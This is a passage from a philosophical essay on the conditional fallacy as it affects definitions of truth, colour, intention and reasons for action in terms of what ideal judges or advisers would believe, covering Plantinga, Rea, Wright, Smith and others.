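Putnam's 1990 version seems to avoid the proof because it makes only the weaker of two claims. The weaker claim is that each statement has some conditions that are ideal for judging it, and the stronger is that one set of conditions is ideal for judging every statement. Brogaard and Salerno point out that line 2 needs the stronger claim because it uses C as the conditions for judging whether C itself obtains. On the weaker claim, the conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study need not be good conditions for judging whether *those* conditions obtain.

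Wright asked whether the two sets of conditions always differ. Good conditions for judging whether there is a chair are being in the study in good light with working eyes and a clear mind. These also seem to be good conditions for judging whether those conditions hold. Some further condition may help with the second judgment but not the first, and Wright invited readers to look for one. Even if they find it, the proof still works if the conditions coincide for any other statement. An antirealist who relies on the weaker claim therefore has to show that the two sets never coincide.

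Brogaard and Salerno thought this only shifted the burden of proof, but they also noticed that the proof needs less than Wright supposed. The conditions don't have to coincide. It is enough if the good conditions for judging some statement could not obtain without that statement being true. The theorem is:

*If, necessarily, p is true if and only if (C □→ Jp), and if, necessarily, p is true whenever C obtains, then p is necessarily true.*

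C stands for whatever conditions suit p. If p is true in every situation where C obtains, then by the definition the judges in those situations believe p. So in any situation, the judges would believe p if C obtained, and by the definition again, p is true there. This makes p a necessary truth. An opponent of the definition therefore needs only one statement that is guaranteed by its own good conditions but is not a necessary truth.

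There are also statements whose good conditions guarantee that they are false. They come from a 1963 paper by the logician F. B. Fitch, and Wright adapted them to rational belief. Suppose a jar holds some coffee beans, and consider this statement:

*The jar holds an odd number of beans, and nobody will ever rationally believe that it does.*

To judge whether the number of beans in the jar is odd and nobody ever believes that it is odd, someone would have to count the beans while keeping track of her own beliefs. If she counts an odd number, she will believe that the number is odd, which makes the second half of the statement false. If she counts an even number, the first half is false. Either way, she would reject the statement, so by the definition it isn't true. The same reasoning applies if we replace "odd" with "even". But if nobody ever forms a view about the jar, one of the two statements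 must be true. The definition therefore implies that somebody must form a view about this jar and every other jar of beans. Choosing the conditions more carefully won't help, because the whole statement is false whenever someone is well placed to judge its first half.

### Rea's stronger argument

Rea tried to show that Plantinga's conclusion follows even if each statement has its own ideal conditions. He considered the statement E, that some rational community has all the evidence needed to judge any statement properly. Suppose that conditions are ideal for judging E, and that E is false. Rea says ideal conditions require infallible evidence one way or the other, so someone has infallible evidence that E is false. But he argues that only a community with all the evidence for every statement could have infallible evidence about E, and if there is such a community, E is true. This contradicts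 the supposition that E is false, so E must be true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it.

By the theorem above, E is then necessarily true, so every possible situation contains a community whose conditions are ideal for judging every statement. By the definition, that community believes everything true and nothing false. Rea called the conclusion that an omniscient agent or community must exist "near-theism", since it doesn't show that the agent is God.

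The argument depends on how demanding the conditions are. Putnam's observer in the study doesn't have infallible evidence, since a clever hologram could fool him, but Putnam considered his conditions very good. An antirealist who requires only sufficiently good conditions can therefore reject Rea's premise about infallible evidence. Rea's argument also moves from "E cannot be false when conditions are ideal for judging it" to "E is true when conditions are ideal for judging it". Brogaard and Salerno note that this is a step in classical logic that many antirealists reject.

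### Intuitionistic logic

Antirealists who follow Dummett have a principled reason to be suspicious of classical logic. If a true statement is one that suitable inquirers would believe, then "p or not p" requires that they would believe p or would believe its denial, and for some statements we have no guarantee that the inquirers would believe either. Intuitionistic logic, originally developed for mathematics, doesn't include this law, and it doesn't allow us to infer p from the fact that "not p" is false.

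In the opening example, we derived from the definition that "no ideal judge exists" is false. An intuitionist cannot infer from this that some ideal judge exists, but she must still accept that result, which is already a problem for anyone who thinks there are no such judges.

Plantinga's own version of the proof also used classical steps, which Brogaard and Salerno's version avoids. Their version derives C directly, without arguing from the falsity of "not C", so each of its thirteen lines is acceptable in intuitionistic logic. The jar example also works for an intuitionist, who can accept that the number of beans is odd or even because anyone could settle the matter by counting.

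### Conditions that nobody could meet

The step from line 8 to line 9 is more doubtful. Suppose ideal conditions are impossible, perhaps because no mind could hold all the evidence. Then "if C, then JC" is necessarily true, but only because C cannot be true. Whether "C □→ JC" follows depends on how we treat subjunctive conditionals with impossible antecedents.

The step to line 9 is valid on the common view that all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true, though Lewis, who preferred that view, admitted that his reasons were not decisive. The step also works if all such conditionals are false, because the antirealist must then accept that C is possible. If C were impossible, "if C obtained, the judges would believe that C does not obtain" would be false. By the definition, "C does not obtain" would then be false too, but it must be true if C is impossible.

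It seems more natural to say that some of these conditionals are true and others false. Moretti (2008) defends the antirealist in this way in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*. In his example, Katie tries to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "If Katie were to square the circle, we would be surprised" seems true, and "if Katie were to square the circle, we would not be surprised" seems false. On this view, we cannot always infer a subjunctive conditional from the corresponding necessary one, so line 9 doesn't follow.

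But this view doesn't solve the problem that the opening example raises for the definition. Suppose, as the antirealist says, that ideal judges are impossible. "If there were ideal judges, they would believe that there are none" looks false in the same way as the second sentence about Katie. If it is false, the definition implies that "no ideal judge exists" is not true, even though ideal judges are impossible. To keep the definition, the antirealist would have to say that ideal judges, if there were any, would believe that there are none.

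### A statement about good conditions

Brogaard and Salerno's own example is the statement S, "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true", where "ideal" can also be read as "sufficiently good". If conditions are ideal for determining whether S is true, then they are ideal for determining whether some statement is true, since S is a statement. So S is true whenever conditions are ideal for determining whether it is true. By the theorem, S is necessarily true.

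S is actually true, since anyone looking at a chair in daylight is in good conditions for determining whether there is a chair. But it should not be necessarily true. Good conditions require someone suitably placed to judge, so if S were necessary, a universe without minds would be impossible. Brogaard and Salerno call this consequence a form of idealism.

The replies that worked against Plantinga and Rea don't work against this example. It assumes only conditions suited to judging S, so it doesn't need a single ideal situation. It doesn't require infallible evidence either, because S follows from the claim that conditions are good for judging it, whatever we mean by "good". The reasoning is valid in intuitionistic logic. An antirealist also can't plausibly say that good conditions for judging S are impossible, since people are often in them.

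Barry Smith suggested to Brogaard and Salerno that the conclusion might be harmless. If sentences are what is true or false, then without people there would be no sentences and so no truths, though there could still be facts. They replied that the proof rules out universes without minds, and so any facts in them.

One of Moretti's two replies was to question axiom 4, which the proof needs in order to show that S is necessary. Nathan Salmon had argued against this axiom with examples of gradual change. Suppose a table could have been made from slightly different wood but not from entirely different wood. If we change the wood a little at a time, each situation is possible relative to the one before, but the last is impossible relative to the first. Without axiom 4, Brogaard and Salerno can still derive S, but not that it is necessary, and S is true anyway.

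Moretti's main reply was to reject the step to line 9 as a general rule. Brogaard and Salerno had anticipated this and answered that the antirealist would also have to show that the conditions for judging S are impossible. Moretti denied that she needs to show this. Once she has rejected the rule, the proof is invalid, whether or not the conditions are possible.

He is right about the proof as written, but the objection can be made without a general rule. Imagine a universe with rocks and no minds, in which minds could have evolved. S is false there. If someone there had been well placed to judge S, she would have believed it, since she would have been able to tell that there were rocks. So the definition makes S true in that universe, even though nobody there can judge anything. This argument uses a single conditional whose "if" part is possible, and it does not use axiom 4.

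The antirealist could reply that in any universe without minds, minds would have been impossible. According to *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, Moretti conjectured that simple reworkings of the proof would fail, or could be dismissed by an antirealist who had reason to reject a modal system as strong as S5. In S5, whatever is possible is necessarily possible, so if minds are possible at all, they would still have been possible in a mindless universe. But an antirealist has a reason to want observers to be possible there. On her definition, the mindless universe contains rocks only if suitably placed observers would have believed it did. If such observers are impossible, then facts about rocks depend on what impossible people would believe.

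### The model-theoretic analysis

*Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* examines when the proofs would be valid. We evaluate "necessarily" over a range of possible situations, and subjunctive conditionals over the nearest ones. Line 9 requires the range to include these nearest situations, but logic alone doesn't guarantee that it does. The paper calls this assumption relation containment and argues that, given background assumptions that antirealists can accept, the inference to line 10 is valid if and only if relation containment holds. The inference to line 13 needs a further condition. The paper offers metaphysical reasons for doubting both conditions and concludes that antirealists need not accept them.

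This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks that the proofs follow from logic alone. But rejecting relation containment creates a problem for the antirealist. When she says that her definition is necessary, she means that it holds throughout the range of "necessarily". If the nearest situations with ideal judges lie outside this range, the definition might not hold there. In that case, her theory does not guarantee that what those judges believe is true even in their own situation, although she consulted them because they could not be wrong.

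The analysis also doesn't undermine the particular counterexamples. We can show that the definition gives the wrong result for the jar just by knowing what a careful person would believe after counting the beans, without a rule that connects necessity with subjunctive conditionals.

### Superassertibility

Wright had earlier suggested another way to connect truth with evidence, without mentioning ideal conditions. A statement is assertible when someone's evidence warrants asserting it. Rea quotes Wright's definition of superassertibility as "assertibility which would be durable under any possible improvement to one's state of information". For example, a positive blood test may warrant a diagnosis of anaemia. If a second test would overturn the diagnosis, the diagnosis is assertible today but not superassertible. It is superassertible if it would stand up to every further test and other relevant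 discovery.

On this view, we start with the evidence that people can get and ask whether their warrant would last as they learned more. Unlike the Peircean view, it doesn't require anyone to have all the evidence at once. No single statement C describes the end of inquiry, so there is nothing to substitute in line 2 of Plantinga's proof.

Rea nevertheless included superassertibility in his list of theories that define truth by what rational beings would believe, and the word "would" causes the familiar difficulty. Suppose the owner of the jar intends to throw it out tomorrow without counting the beans, and we have good evidence that nobody will ever count them. "Nobody will ever count these beans" is therefore assertible. But counting them is one way to improve our information, and it would make the statement false, so the statement is not superassertible even if nobody ever counts the beans.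 Statements about the past are less affected, since counting the beans this afternoon would not change our evidence that nobody had counted them by noon.

In his paper of 2000, Wright recommended a different change, which was to define p's truth only for situations in which good conditions obtain.

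## The view that judgment settles truth only where conditions are good

Wright had made the same change eight years earlier, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), while discussing colour. The simple subjunctive definition puts the good conditions on one side of the biconditional, together with the verdict. Wright moved them to the front, so that they apply to both sides:

*If C obtains, then p is true if and only if the judges judge that p.*

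Wright called a sentence of this form a provisional equation, and a definition of truth built on it is a provisoed definition. Take Johnston's shy chameleon, which is green in the dark and blushes red when people are about to see it. On the provisoed definition, if normal viewers are looking at the chameleon in good light, it is green if and only if they judge that it is green. When they look, it has already blushed, so it isn't green and they don't judge that it is, as the definition requires. In the dark, the condition about viewers and light isn't met, so the definition implies nothing about the chameleon's colour and cannot wrongly imply that it isn't green.

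The chameleon's blush is not a counterexample to the provisoed definition, which compares the animal's colour in the light with the verdict people reach in that same light. The blush was a problem for the simple definition because it compared the chameleon's colour in the dark with the verdict people would reach in the light.

The "if" at the front cannot be the weak one of elementary logic. Suppose C requires a judge who has checked every whole number one at a time. We know without investigation that nobody will ever finish. The weak conditional would then be a priori true, since its "if" part is false, and arithmetic would pass as judgment-dependent merely because its ideal judge cannot exist. We therefore need the subjunctive conditional, together with the assumption that C is possible. Writing "↔" for "if and only if", the definition becomes:

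*C □→ (p ↔ Jp)*

In the nearest situations where C obtains, p and Jp now agree, so one would be true if C obtained exactly when the other would:

*(C □→ p) if and only if (C □→ Jp)*

To get back to the simple definition, we would have to replace "C □→ p" with p. This assumes that C's obtaining would not change whether p is true, and the chameleon is a counterexample to that assumption. The provisoed definition is the simple one without this assumption.

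Plantinga's proof fails for the same reason. Substituting C for p shows only that if ideal conditions obtained, the judges would believe that they did. The simple definition let Plantinga infer from this that ideal conditions do obtain, because it makes true whatever the judges would believe under ideal conditions. The provisoed definition doesn't allow that step. It also allows "No ideal judge exists" to be true. Ideal judges would reject that claim, but it would be false in their situation.

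### Settling the facts or tracking them

In a later summary of *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright says truth might be correspondence to the facts in one subject and superassertibility in another. He wanted to find out, one subject at a time, whether good judgments settle the truth or only match it.

A true provisional equation doesn't show whether judgments settle the facts, because the judges' verdicts might only detect facts that are independent of them, as litmus paper detects acidity. Wright therefore set four tests, and claimed that judgments settle the facts only if a provisional equation passes all of them.

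**The biconditional is a priori.** Anyone who has the concept of red can work out, without investigating, that in good light a thing is red if and only if normal viewers judge that it is. Shape fails this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's reason was that we apply words like "square" by measuring as well as by looking, and that measurement overrides looking when they conflict. A surface is approximately square if and only if correct measurement would find four roughly equal sides and four roughly right angles. Someone could understand this and still not know whether careful looking would give the same result. The two methods do agree, but Wright called this a "deep fact of experience".

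The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explain why it matters whether we need experience to know that the best judgments about squareness are right. If we did, we could conceive of those judgments being wrong, and to conceive of that is already to think of a thing's shape as something they don't settle.

Wright requires the conditions to be substantive, which rules out conditions that amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly". The conditions for colour meet this requirement, since we can list them as light, distance, attention and statistically normal eyesight. Wright asked for normal conditions rather than ideal ones for the same reason, because he thought ideal conditions would turn out to mean whatever helps people judge colours reliably. A person's judgments about her own intentions at first fail the requirement, because the natural conditions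 include her not deceiving herself. People deceive themselves in endlessly many ways, and excluding them all comes close to excluding every way in which she could be wrong.

Wright required that we be able to describe the conditions C without relying on the facts in question, and he called this independence. It is separate from the question whether C's obtaining would change p. Colour meets this requirement because we can check the light and the viewer's eyes without first knowing the colour of the object. The viewer needs the concept of red, but Wright did not count that against the equation, since he was not trying to define red in other terms.

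Shape raises a similar problem. A square table seen from the corner of a room looks like a diamond or a trapezium, so a viewer has to walk round it to judge its shape. Because this takes time, we have to add the condition that the table keeps its shape while she walks. But that condition assumes that the table has a shape before she reaches a verdict. Wright suggested replacing her with a team who look from all sides at once and pool their reports. Even if this works, shape still fails the a priori test.

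Moral judgments cannot avoid the problem in this way. Wright's example is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The judge must know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and attend to everything relevant. She must also be morally suitable, with the right principles or sensitivity, since a callous person could meet all the other conditions and see nothing wrong with the remark. Whether she is suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions presuppose some of the facts her judgment was supposed to settle. They also come close to guaranteeing that she is right, which violates the requirement that they be substantive. Wright concluded that moral values are not like colours in this respect.

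**Nothing else explains the match better.** In Wright's view, red passes this test because the best explanation of why the equation for red is a priori is that judgments made in good conditions settle which things are red. Pain passes the other three tests but fails this one. Anyone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. We know this without investigation, and the condition, having the concept, is substantial and assumes nothing about whether she is in pain. But the match exists because she feels her pain directly and so cannot get it wrong, not because her judgment puts her in pain.

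Johnston argued that even red cannot be judgment-dependent. "John believes that the apple is red because the apple is red" can be an ordinary causal explanation, involving light from the apple reaching his eyes. If "the apple is red" is a priori equivalent to "everyone well placed to judge the apple believes that it is red", Johnston thought we should be able to swap one for the other, giving "John believes that the apple is red because everyone well placed to judge it, including John, believes that it is red". That doesn't explain why John has his belief.

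*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* finds the argument convincing if a priori equivalents can replace each other in causal explanations. I doubt that they always can. "The road is wet because it rained" is a good explanation, but "the road is wet because it rained and either it snowed or it didn't" is a strange one, though the two "because" clauses are a priori equivalent. Wright could also reply that his equation makes redness and judgment equivalent only given C. This reply is weaker because John is usually in good conditions when he looks at an apple.

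### One's own intentions

Wright cared about intention because of a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. We usually know what we intend without watching our own behaviour, much as we know that we are in pain. But intentions also resemble character traits like bravery, because they have to fit what we go on to do.

Wright proposed that people's judgments about what they intend help to settle what they intend. The obvious alternative is that people look inward and find the intention there, but Wright thought this view faced a difficulty that Wittgenstein had raised about meaning. Someone who means addition by "plus" is committed to the answer 125 when she adds 67 and 58, even if she has never added those numbers before. If a particular feeling came over her whenever she used the word, the feeling would not contain that answer. She would have to interpret the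 feeling, and then interpret the interpretation in turn. If meaning were an inner fact of this kind, she could not learn how to go on by finding it.

He first had to remove the condition that the person is not deceiving herself. Suppose Priya considers the question attentively and judges that she intends to apply for a job. We normally take her word for it, because treating someone as a rational speaker involves presuming that she isn't deceiving herself unless we have evidence that she is. Wright therefore deleted the condition:

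*If Priya has the concept of intention and is attending to the question, then she intends to apply for the job if and only if she judges that she does.*

Some sentences of this form are false, since some people do deceive themselves. But Wright claimed that we are justified, without investigation, in believing any particular one until we learn something that counts against it. This is coherent, just as we can reasonably expect each ticket in a large lottery to lose while knowing that one will win.

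Wright then asked why we are entitled to this default. He answered that Priya's opinion about her intention settles the matter provisionally. If her intention were a fact entirely separate from her opinion of it, we ought to suspend judgment until we had checked her record. On his account, her behaviour can still override her opinion. If she lets three deadlines pass with the form half filled in on her desk, we may conclude that she never really intended to apply.

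This result is weaker than the one for red, because the equation is only believable by default, not true a priori. The evidence against Priya's opinion also suggests that there was a fact about her intention that she got wrong. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* raises this doubt, along with the question of what the account implies about the intentions of animals, which have no opinions about what they intend.

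The philosopher Paul Boghossian made a deeper objection. A judgment can settle something only if it has a content, which is what it judges to be so. An account on which judgments settle all facts about mental content therefore presupposes facts of the kind it is meant to explain. The lecture notes accept this for belief but find no argument that extends it to every other mental state. If the objection holds only for belief, Priya's judgment could still settle what she intends, as long as something else settled what she judges. But Wright would then have no account of how she knows her own beliefs.

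### Changes that the judgment causes

The proviso protects the definition from changes that C brings about, but not from changes that the judgment brings about. A second chameleon, for example, might be indifferent to light and company but turn red as soon as anyone judges that it is green. A viewer sees in daylight that it is green and judges that it is. The proviso holds because C obtains, but the chameleon is now red, so the biconditional is false.

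Intentions provide a less fanciful case. Tom thinks about his brother's wedding and realizes that he intends to stay away. He is ashamed of this and gives up the intention at once. He is attentive, has the concept of intention and isn't deceiving himself, yet judging that he has the intention causes him to lose it.

No chameleons like this are known, but the equation has to be a priori. We would therefore have to be able to rule such things out without investigation, and we can't.

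A defender might reply that the viewer judges only that the chameleon was green when she looked, which is true. This reply works when her evidence is complete before the change begins, but not if the chameleon blushes as soon as she starts to form an opinion, before she has seen it properly. The reply also suits judgments that track facts better than judgments that settle them, because it puts the fact in place before the judgment. Tom did intend to stay away a moment before he noticed, but on that description his noticing contributed nothing to the intention.

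Another reply is to add to C that the thing doesn't change colour while the viewer is making up her mind. This condition caused trouble for shape, and Wright thought colour didn't need it because one look is usually enough. If we add it to exclude the second chameleon, the conditions for colour also rely on facts about colour that no judgment has yet settled, so colour fails the independence test.

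*Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013) considers the repairs that Johnston, Simon Blackburn and Wright proposed, then develops one that makes the favourable conditions relative, and concludes that response-dependence can survive the conditional fallacy. One way to make the conditions relative could be to choose different ones for different things. Daylight is a bad condition for judging the colour of unexposed photographic paper because it darkens the paper. A brief look in weak light might be better, as it is for rhodopsin. But someone has to decide which conditions suit which things. If we pick conditions that don't change a thing's colour, we rely on facts about its colour before judgment has settled them. If we pick them by studying what light does to its pigment, the pigment largely settles what colour the thing is, a role Wright gave to judgment.

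### What is true where nobody is well placed

The provisoed definition avoids the first chameleon case because it implies nothing about situations in which C fails. But C fails in most situations, including that of the tomato in the dark cupboard, which the simple definition got right. Helen's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. The provisoed definition gives the right result for her visit to the clinic but implies nothing about her morning at home, which is what we wanted to know about. It leaves even more open where nobody has ever met the conditions, as with questions about an AI system whose concepts no human has learned.

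A defender could accept that there is no truth about the colours of things in the dark. Then shutting a tomato in a dark cupboard removes every fact about its colour, and opening the door restores them. She could instead say that there are such truths and that something other than judgment settles them. But whatever makes the tomato red in the dark is presumably still there when someone opens the door. If it makes the tomato red then too, the viewer's judgment doesn't settle the tomato's colour even in good light.

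Pettit's account, on which "red" refers to whatever property makes things look red in normal conditions, suggests a better answer. The tomato in the cupboard has the same surface structure as tomatoes people have judged red in daylight, so it is red. The chameleon in the dark has the same arrangement of pigment as things people have judged green, so it is green. Nobody has to look at either of them, and the result is right in both cases, including the one that refuted the simple definition.

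Pettit's account conflicts with Wright's view that judgments made in good conditions settle the truth. Pettit holds that human responses settle which property the word "red" refers to, but whether a particular tomato has that property depends on the tomato. Even when many normal viewers see the tomato in daylight, their judgments only detect the property.

The account also needs a subjunctive conditional. Tomatoes that people have judged red in daylight share many properties, such as having grown on a plant. To single out the relevant one, we have to say that it leads people to judge things red, so that things with it would look red in good light and things without it would not. This conditional is safer than the simple definition's because it concerns things that keep the property while people look at them. It is in effect Lewis's repair, and it likewise cannot cover statements such as "nobody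 is looking at the chameleon". There is also little reason to expect a single underlying state in everyone who intends to go shopping. Even for colour there may be no single property, and Jackson and Pettit conceded in 2002 that observers might not converge on one.

Wright gives another answer in his book, a few pages before he introduces the proviso. He imagines that everyone becomes colour-blind. Nobody would then be a normal viewer, so the definition with the proviso would not settle what colour anything is. Wright nevertheless says that colours "need not have changed", because the judgments we would have made with our present eyesight need not have changed.

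This is sensible for the tomato, but it is a subjunctive conditional about a situation in which C fails. It again gives the wrong answer for the first chameleon in the dark, since with our present eyesight we would have judged it red. Restricting the conditional to things whose colour would stay the same if someone looked would require us to compare the tomato's colour in the light with its colour in the dark. The definition with the proviso gives the tomato no colour in the dark, so we would have to learn that colour from some other source, such as its pigment, before we could say which unjudged things the conditional covers.

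## The view that ideal judges should assess the actual case

On both definitions discussed so far, the judges assess the situation they are in. The simple definition then applies their verdict to a different situation, where it may be wrong, and the definition with the proviso applies it only to their own. But people often judge situations they are not in. An investigator with a flight recorder can work out why a plane crashed although she was not on board, and nothing she learns changes the crash. So we might make the judges as well placed as we like and ask them about our situation instead of their own. Moral philosophers developed this idea to rescue definitions of a person's good and of reasons for acting.

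### Example and advice

Suppose that Nora has a reason to do something if and only if she would be moved to do it were she fully informed and fully rational. Nora is bad at judging risks and is about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. She seems to have a good reason to take a short course in probability, or at least to have someone check her sums. But a fully rational Nora would judge risks perfectly and see no point in either. The definition therefore implies that the actual Nora has no reason to improve her reasoning, and that nobody else does either, because nobody's fully rational self needs to reason better.

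*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) calls this definition naïve subjectivism. Michael Smith called it the example model, because the ideal self sets an example for the actual self to copy. *Internal Reasons* (Smith 2009, first published in 1995) starts from a link between what is desirable for someone in certain circumstances and what she would desire if she were fully rational. Overton (1996) noted in a review that philosophers had construed this link in two ways. Smith preferred the advice model, on which Nora has a reason to do something if and only if her fully rational self would want the *actual* Nora to do it. The fully rational Nora knows that the actual Nora misjudges risks, so she wants the actual Nora to take the course.

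Smith's main example, adapted from Gary Watson, is a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. She is so angry that she would smash her opponent in the face with her racquet if she went near her. A fully rational version of the player would be calm and would walk over to shake hands, so on the example model the actual player has a reason to walk over. On the advice model, her rational self takes the anger into account and wants the actual player to leave the court and calm down.

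Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, had made the same move for a person's good. We imagine a person, A, with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and perfect powers of reasoning, and call this idealized version A+. We then ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). Railton's wording needs care because a desire can have effects of its own. Suppose Omar lies awake because he tries too hard to sleep, and would fall asleep if he tried to stay awake. His ideal self might want him to want to stay awake, but staying awake would not be good for him. We should ask what his ideal self wants to happen to him, which is that he sleeps.

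The advice model also covers reasons that disappear once a person is informed, which David Sobel called fragile. In Sobel's example, a food has such a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. An ideal self who has already tasted it has no reason to eat it, but would still recommend it to the actual self.

In Robertson's own, more extreme example, Emma's brain makes her incapable of sound reasoning. A pill would cure her, but it causes endless agony in anyone who takes it while able to reason soundly even once. Emma has a reason to take it, yet any version of her who could reason her way to that conclusion ought not to. Robertson offered this as an apparent counterexample to Bernard Williams's view that we have a reason to do something only if we could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives we already have. An adviser avoids this problem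 because she can reason soundly and recommend the pill without taking it herself.

### What belongs to the case

The advice depends on which facts about the actual person the adviser takes as given. If she ignores the squash player's anger, she will recommend shaking hands. But she can't take every desire as given. Williams described a man who wants to drink from a glass of petrol because he believes it is gin, and a good adviser would not help him drink it.

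Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, proposed a way to decide which of a person's desires an adviser can discard and which she has to work with. Some desires depend on others through reasoning. The man wants to drink from this glass because he wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass holds gin. The adviser can discard his desire to drink from the glass because it rests on a mistake. His desire for a gin and tonic doesn't depend on another desire, so she has to work with it. She also has to work with what he is able to do, since nobody would advise a friend to fly to the office by flapping her arms.

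Tubert accepts the strong consequence that we never have a reason we are incapable of recognizing and responding to. Suppose Victor's pride makes him unable to believe that he owes his sister an apology. If the adviser must take this incapacity as given, she will not advise him to apologize, and so he has no reason to. Many people would say that he has an excellent reason to apologize and that his pride is stopping him from seeing it.

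According to Tubert, Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that the advice model escapes the fallacy only by losing the connection between reasons and motivation that its supporters wanted. The rational self wants the actual self to do something, but does not thereby want to do anything herself, and the actual self may not want to do it. Sobel made a similar point about the squash player. When she is angry, she may not notice that she has a reason to leave the court, and if she were calm, she would no longer have that reason. So there may be no version of her whom the reason moves to leave. Tubert replies that the adviser starts from desires the player already has and recommends only what she can do, so the reason could explain her leaving even if in fact she stays.

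This dispute matters less for truth, since a fact doesn't have to be able to motivate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) mentions another puzzle, due to Matthew Bedke, about why a more rational version of someone would have any desires about what the actual person does. The rational version might find the actual person's projects dull or embarrassing. If we stipulate that she cares about what is good for the actual person, we use the notion that the definition was meant to explain. A judge of facts doesn't need to care about the actual person in this way, and only has to consider the question.

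### When the adviser joins in

The model works only if the advice does not affect the life of the person it is about. On Kate Manne's theory of reasons, by contrast, someone has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. This adviser is "a flesh and blood human being", informed, wise and good at getting through to people. Hyun (2015) criticizes the theory in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*.

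Hyun imagines Ms Introvert, who gets lonely like anyone else but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. She has seen nobody for a long time and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call the friend. But a conversation with the ideal adviser would exhaust her, and she would then not want to call anyone. Hyun quotes Johnson's 1999 account of the fallacy, which covers this case because it includes conflicts between the two halves of the conditional. Talking to the adviser prevents the motivation that the theory requires her to have afterwards.

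Manne had suggested dealing with such problems by choosing the right conversation. A man who doesn't know that his glass contains petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, but he would lose interest as soon as his adviser told him. So the adviser could say only that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks, and ask whether he would like to know more. Hyun accepts this reply in his case, but no conversation is short enough for Ms Introvert. An ideal self who knows that Ms Introvert is lonely, but never speaks to her, would want her to call.

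### Judging one situation from another

The same separation gives a general definition of truth. Let w be the situation we are asking about, and let v be the situation most like w in which the ideal conditions C obtain. On the simple subjunctive definition, p is true of w if and only if the judges in v judge that p holds of v. The actual-case definition changes one letter:

*p is true of w if and only if the judges in v judge that p holds of w.*

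Let w be a night on which the shy chameleon sits unobserved in the dark, and let v be a situation in which people look at it in good light. In v it has blushed, so they see a red animal, but they are judging its colour in w. If they know how its pigment is arranged in w, and that leaves with pigment arranged like that look green, they judge that it is green in w, and the definition now gives the right answer.

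The actual-case definition also gives the right answer about the statement "no ideal judge exists". The judges in v know that they exist but that w contains nobody like them, so they correctly judge that the statement is true of w. Plantinga's proof fails for the same reason. It relied on ideal judges believing that ideal conditions obtain where they are. On the actual-case definition, ideal conditions obtain in w only if the judges believe that ideal conditions obtain in w, and they don't.

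The definition can even handle the statement that the jar holds an odd number of beans and nobody will ever believe that it does. This is true in w, where nobody ever counts the beans. Anyone in w who counted them would make the second half false. A judge in v can count the beans in her own jar, find an odd number and conclude that the jar in w also holds an odd number, since her counting added and removed nothing. Her belief doesn't make the statement false in w because she isn't in w.

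By the general result, anyone who accepts the simple definition as a necessary truth must hold that p is true if and only if p would be true if C obtained, and the chameleon is a counterexample. Replacing p with "p holds of w" avoids this problem, because the same derivation then shows only that p holds of w if and only if p would still hold of w if C obtained. This is harmless because what is true of a particular situation does not vary with the situation from which we describe it. Similarly, "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, but "it rained on Monday" stays true.

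The view can still give the wrong verdict when C already obtains in w. The situation most like w in which C obtains is then w itself, so the judges are again inside the situation they are judging. The second chameleon, for example, is unaffected by a viewer's presence but turns red as soon as anyone judges that it is green. A viewer in w who judges it green is therefore wrong. We can avoid this verdict by always consulting judges in some other situation, who would see that the viewer's judgment had turned the animal red. But then the judgment of a normal viewer looking at a thing in good light no longer settles its colour, even though she was the model for ideal judges.

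### Fixing responses with "actually"

A related device fixes the responses of the judges. To keep grass green even after Yates's imagined surgery, which swaps everyone's experiences of red and green, we can add a word:

*A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal people as they actually are.*

Philosophers call this rigidifying the definition. The word "actually" refers to our own situation even when we are describing another, as in "the runner who actually won might have lost". Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone worked out a logic for it in 1980, which helps to separate the question of what would be true if our responses changed from the question of what is true if we are mistaken about our responses. Suppose we define "sweet" in this way. Sugar would still be sweet if people had different tongues, because the definition depends on the tongues we actually have. But if everyone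 who has tried a certain berry had a heavy cold and found it bitter, and we learn that it tastes sweet to healthy people, then the berry was sweet all along.

Rigidifying prevents errors that come from changes in people's responses. It doesn't help with the chameleon, because the chameleon itself changes: it would blush in front of normal people exactly as they are. To avoid both kinds of error, we have to fix the responses and also ask about the situation as it is when nobody is looking.

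The device also gives our own responses a special status. This is worrying in ethics, where it seems arbitrary that cruelty should be bad because of how we happen to feel. In the 1989 symposium, Lewis explained value by what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He considered adding "actually" but thought it made this worry harder to express without removing it. With the word added, "if we had enjoyed cruelty, cruelty would have been good" is false. But imagine people who enjoy cruelty even under ideal conditions and define "good" in the same way. Their "actually" refers to their own situation, so when they call cruelty good, what they say is true in their language, and nothing in the definition shows that our responses are better than theirs.

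One reply is that every community's words depend on its own responses, so these people mean something different by "good" and are not contradicting us. That is plausible for "sweet" but hard to accept for "good", since we think they are wrong about cruelty and want to argue with them.

Smith replied that fully rational people with full information would end up with the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. If so, we don't need to privilege anyone's responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richard Joyce rejected this because he thought the outcome would depend on the desires people started with. Smith's argument requires that what people want for its own sake be open to rational criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his account of such criticism in *The Moral Problem* was wrong, although he thinks there is a more promising one.

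### Using responses to pick out a property

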